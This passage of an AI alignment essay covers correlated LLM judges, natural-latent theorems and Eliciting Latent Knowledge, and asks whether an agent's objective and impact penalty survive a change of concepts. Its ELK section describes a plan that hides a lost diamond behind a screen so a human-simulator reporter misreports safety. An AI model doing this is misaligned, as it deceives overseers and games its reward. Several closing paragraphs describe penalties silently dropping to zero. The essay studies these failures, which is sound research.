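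They then had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. A judge of side effects could be too lenient in the same way towards an agent that shares its blind spots.

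Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.39. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This gives 2.18 for the nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Two judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.44 independent ones. For comparison, the invented odds of an ontology shift that breaks both the goal and the penalty imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their failures. (The last two figures are not from a published source.)

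Choosing models from different families may not solve the problem. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones. Errors were slightly less correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families on one dataset, but more correlated on another.

These results may overstate the danger for an objective and a penalty, because all the judges in a panel answer the same question. An objective and a penalty answer different ones, such as whether a robot delivered the cup and how much else it changed, so a model could get one right and the other wrong. The correlations also come from fixed models on ordinary test questions and could be higher or lower after a change of concepts.

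### An experiment that would test both terms

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers gave an agent an objective and an impact penalty based on the same learned world model, changed that model's concepts, and measured the effect on each.

SafeLife would be a convenient place to test whether sharing an encoder makes the objective and the penalty fail together, because the game records the true state of every cell and researchers could check both terms without relying on another model's judgement. They could train one encoder to supply both the task reward and the penalty, then introduce new kinds of cell while the encoder kept learning. For comparison, other agents could use two separate encoders or keep the penalty's encoder frozen. If the objective and the penalty failed together more often with one encoder than with two, the difference would measure the effect of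 sharing it. Making the encoder learn new concepts would be hard, and if a simple map could turn its new features back into the old ones, the experiment would only repeat what the probe studies found.

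## Natural latents: when a concept survives a change of model

The probe studies could show whether a concept had survived an update only after the update. Designers who write an objective and an impact penalty would like to know in advance which concepts will carry over to any later model. John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem that gives a partial answer. It grew out of an older question about what people's values refer to.

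### Values refer to hidden variables

A latent, or hidden variable, is a quantity in a model that helps explain observations but is never observed directly. Trees are hidden variables, because people infer them from the light that reaches their eyes. Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most of what people value consists of hidden variables in their own models. For example, a person can want a stranger to be happy, and not just to smile, without ever finding out whether the stranger is happy.

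An AI that tries to help this person can plan with the person's model, whose predictions may be wrong, or with its own better model, which may not contain the variables the person cares about. Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't solve the problem. They would rank a world low if its pictures included news photographs of mass graves, and the AI might conclude that they prefer killings nobody reports.

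Wentworth thought the hard part was pointing an AI to the right concepts rather than specifying human values. If so, an impact penalty has the same problem even if its designers keep human values out of it, because "vase" and "broken" are hidden variables too.

Some hidden variables correspond to something outside the model. An alien with very different concepts could still notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. The theorem builds on this kind of repetition, and the ghosts in Wentworth's objection to attainable utility lack it.

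### A translator or a simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) approaches the problem from the AI's side, using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show if the machinery carries out a plan, and a search procedure chooses plans whose predicted footage still shows the diamond. Such a plan might place a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, as *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* explains. To find out whether the network predicts the screen, the designers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions from the network's internal variables.

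*Core assumptions of ELK* describes two reporters training could produce. A direct translator reports whether the diamond is in the vault, while a human simulator reports whether people will believe it is. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases can't separate them.

The designers could use one reporter for both terms. They would calculate u from its answer to whether the diamond is safe, and R from its answer to whether the plan damaged anything else. If the reporter is a human simulator, a plan that loses the diamond and hides the damage behind the screen gets the highest score on u and no penalty. Training two reporters would help little if both learned from people who had watched the same footage. (This section's applications to objectives and penalties, and the related calculations, come from no published source.)

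### Two conditions on a hidden variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation must exist, not how to train one. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variables determine hers, whatever his turn out to be. For an agent that changes its concepts, Alice stands for the old model and Bob for the new one.

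The answer uses two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the hidden variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so the variable explains everything the two have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A natural latent meets both conditions, at least approximately. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is one example. We would measure almost the same temperature in any sizeable pocket of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more from the molecules in one pocket about those in a distant one.

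The central theorem is that any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. The mediator accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. A redundant variable can be recovered from either one alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and the mediator must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's variables mediate, so if Alice's variable is redundant, Bob's model determines it.

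A converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since it trivially explains everything it shares with X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's variable survives both choices only if each set of observations reveals it, which is the redundancy condition. If her variable mediates but isn't redundant, at least one of Bob's possible models will lack it, though others may still contain it.

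Approximate versions of the conditions give an approximate guarantee:

H(Alice's variable | Bob's variable) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds. ε_med is the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that Bob's variable leaves unexplained, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's variable after seeing only one set.

Surviving a change of model doesn't make a variable useful. A constant is perfectly redundant and survives every change, but it is useless as a penalty.

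### Two batches of 1,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The majority is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and a more careful version of the proof halves that bound.

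The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. A batch with 510 heads and one with 900 heads have the same majority but lead to very different predictions about the next batch. But if the new model's variables mediate, an old concept needs only redundancy to carry over.

How much of the bias carries over depends on how finely the old model records it. For a nearly fair coin, 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.016 (one standard error). A second agent might model the coin by its shape and centre of mass and never use the word "bias". If that agent's variables explain everything the two batches have in common, they must still roughly determine the bias. The table gives the average uncertainty, in bits, for three levels of detail.

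| How the old model records the bias | Before any flips | After one batch | Most that can remain in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below one half | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| In ten equal bands | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| In 1,000 equal bands | 10 | 5.6 | No useful limit |

In the last row, the theorem's limit is 11.2 bits, which is more than the uncertainty about the coin's bias before any flips. So although the two agents share a concept of bias, the theorem doesn't guarantee that their concepts match to three decimal places.

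### What the theorem offers each term

Suppose a robot adjusts a machine that stamps out parts, some sound and some faulty. A careless robot could jolt a second machine, next to the first, out of alignment. The objective is 1 if more than half of the first machine's parts are sound. The penalty is the size of any change in the second machine's share of sound parts. Each machine behaves like Carol's coin, and the robot's models are based on batches of 1,000 parts.

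If the penalty records the share in ten bands, both terms should mostly carry over to a new model that makes the same predictions. If it records the share in thousandths, the theorem covers only the objective. The new model might keep a detailed share for the second machine, but it might instead keep only the record of one batch, which can't show a change of 0.001. The robot would then pursue its goal without a working penalty for small jolts.

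With coarse bands, the penalty also misses some damage. A jolt that lowers the share from 0.98 to 0.91 leaves it in the top band, so the penalty is zero even though the machine now makes more than four times as many faulty parts. Larger batches would allow finer bands, but determining the share to within 0.001 could take 250,000 parts.

A penalty also tends to use more variables than an objective. Two batches of 1,000 flips have different majorities for about 1.8 per cent of coins, so an objective that depends on one such variable will usually be unaffected. But in a penalty that covers 1,000 machines, the two batches would classify about 18 variables differently.

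Many side effects leave redundant evidence. A smashed vase scatters pieces across the floor, so either half of a photograph may show that it is broken. Other side effects leave evidence in only one place or nowhere. If a lamp overheats one bottle in a wine cellar, the reading on a thermometer at the far end hardly changes, and until the heat spreads, the cellar has no single temperature that could be measured at either end. The theorem therefore protects a penalty for small, local damage less than it protects a penalty for damage with widespread effects.

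The penalty can fail even when the concept of a share survives, because the penalty also depends on the baseline. The theorem assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but two models can make the same predictions about everything the robot observes and still differ on the baseline. Suppose the robot's jolt lowers the second machine's share from 0.9 to 0.7. If the new model falsely implies that wear would have lowered it to 0.7 anyway, the penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.

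### When a discovery changes the predictions

Agreement about predictions is a strong assumption for an agent that has just made a discovery, but Wentworth and Lorell require it only for the two sets of observations in question. A discovery about distant galaxies could leave every prediction about the stamping machines unchanged, and the concept of a share would then survive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to choose concepts that future theories will preserve, as general relativity preserves Newtonian gravity under ordinary conditions.

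If the discovery does change the relevant predictions, even slightly, the guarantee can fail completely. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which two agents consider a channel that carries million-bit messages. The output always equals the input under one theory, but is random and independent of the input under the other. One agent is almost certain of the first theory and gives the second a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The other agent has these probabilities reversed.

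Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used to fit his map. A run of 50 heads provides the same amount of evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message, while the second agent's is empty. Each latent satisfies the conditions almost perfectly for its own agent, but the two differ by a million bits.

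The same post offers a partial repair. Each agent can build a natural latent by predicting each part of the data from the rest and sampling from the prediction. In the example, the latents still contain very different amounts of information, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any value implies about the data. A later addition proves a general bound of this kind, which it calls "mediocre" because it grows with the number of variables.

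Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. One imagined a short neuroscience paper that settles which of two theories of brain activity is right, and thought that researchers who read it should change their concepts drastically. Another thought a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each theory, along with a probability for each, rather than blend incompatible theories into one set. Such an agent could calculate u and R under both theories and average the results, but it would still need to define each term in each theory.

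The first reader also suggested judging two models by whether they recommend similar actions and predict similar results when somebody intervenes. This would suit an impact penalty better than comparing their predictions about passive observations.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, one reader reasoned that if the theorem tolerated slightly different predictions, even a superintelligence would need counterparts to human concepts wherever it didn't predict much better than people. That would still be least reassuring where the AI has learned the most. The reply from the paper's side was that this was correct, but the theorem lacks that tolerance. A version based on Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by the length of the programs that express them, is more robust.

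Designers could test their variables against some changes of belief in advance. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers an agent that spreads its probability over several theories. If a variable stays natural however the agent shifts that probability between them, it is natural under each theory. The designers of the stamping robot could vary the probabilities of the theories the robot already considers, and drop any variable from u or R that stops being natural. The test can't cover a theory nobody has thought of yet.

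The theorem's conditions guarantee that a concept survives, but a concept that doesn't meet them may survive too. When people learned that water is H₂O, they changed many of their predictions about water but kept the concept.

### Noise and the missing half bit

Some of the most precise criticism concerns how close real variables can come to being natural latents. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of two observers who see the same random bit, which is an exact natural latent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a fresh random bit replaces what the second observer sees, the two observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative variable can be recovered exactly from each observation alone. The theorem is therefore useful only in its approximate form when observations are noisy.

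*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how good the approximation can be. Alice and Bob each observe a long run of rolls of the same biased die. If Alice also sees Bob's rolls, she has twice the data, which halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. That is worth half a bit, however much data she started with. So any concept that explains all the agreement between the two runs contains about half a bit that one run can't supply. The gap shrinks if the concept can leave a little of the agreement unexplained. For two nearly identical observations with bell-curve noise, the best compromise has an error of about a fifth of a bit on each condition.

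This is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's bound, which allows for error. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* likewise says only that 1,000 rolls determine a die's bias "to reasonable precision". But the result means that more data won't make the complete bias redundant, so designers have to choose a coarser version, as in the table, and decide which differences they can safely leave out of u and R.

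In *$500 Bounty Problem*, a reader distinguished a coin's full bias, which either batch lets us estimate equally well, from whether the bias is above one half, which either batch nearly determines. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is a natural latent of the first, looser kind, there is also a coarser one of the second kind, with comparable errors. Their first proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026. Researchers find the looser kind easier to detect in data, so the result should make it easier to look for concepts that survive a change of model.

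It is unclear how much of what people care about would qualify. As a reader of the 2025 paper pointed out, people often value things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining. In the vault, a scale and a second camera could each provide information about whether the diamond is present, giving the redundancy the theorem requires, but a thief who fooled both would remove that redundancy. Applying the theory to present systems may also be premature. Asked about uses in AI safety, an author replying in the discussion said that anyone applying it directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused".

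### Rescuing a value after a change of physics

The theorem concerns whether a translation exists. Whether an agent should still care about the translated concept is a separate question, which Yudkowsky addressed in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no basic substance called heat, or they could decide that this motion is heat and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters. Yudkowsky recommends the second response as a default, meaning that an agent who valued X and learns that X consists of Y should value Y in the same way.

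The default is less clear when one word covered two things. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide whether both still counted. Armstrong's work on extending concepts deals with the same kind of split.

A false theory creates a different problem. Physicists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had decided that caloric made warmth good could look for its nearest match in the new physics, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky suggests instead going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory, and attaching that feeling to the motion of particles.

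An impact penalty may need the same treatment. Suppose a robot runs a gas boiler to heat a bath to 40 degrees, and the pipes pass through a wine cellar. Its objective is based on the bath's temperature, but its penalty is based on the amount of caloric that enters the cellar. When the robot learns modern physics, the objective carries over easily, but the penalty drops to zero because caloric doesn't exist. If the designers replace caloric with electricity, the penalty stays at zero, because the boiler burns gas. To choose a replacement that works, they need to remember that they wanted to protect the wine. A penalty based on the cellar's temperature would not have needed this repair, provided the heat had time to spread evenly.

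One reader questioned how far such substitutions should go, asking whether someone who wants orange juice should get lemonade when there is no juice. Yudkowsky offers no general rule and leaves open which explicit moral theories an AI should preserve and which it should trace back to earlier intuitions. He also presents the default as a claim about what people should do, which an AI won't follow unless its designers build it in.

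The boiler robot's designers would need to give it the rule for rescuing the penalty before it learns the new physics. Yudkowsky compares someone who is still confused about warmth with two agents, one that has stopped valuing it and one that values the motion of particles. The confused person can still respond to arguments for either position, but the two agents are each consistent and have no wish to change. Similarly, if the robot has already settled on a penalty of zero, it will see nothing to repair.
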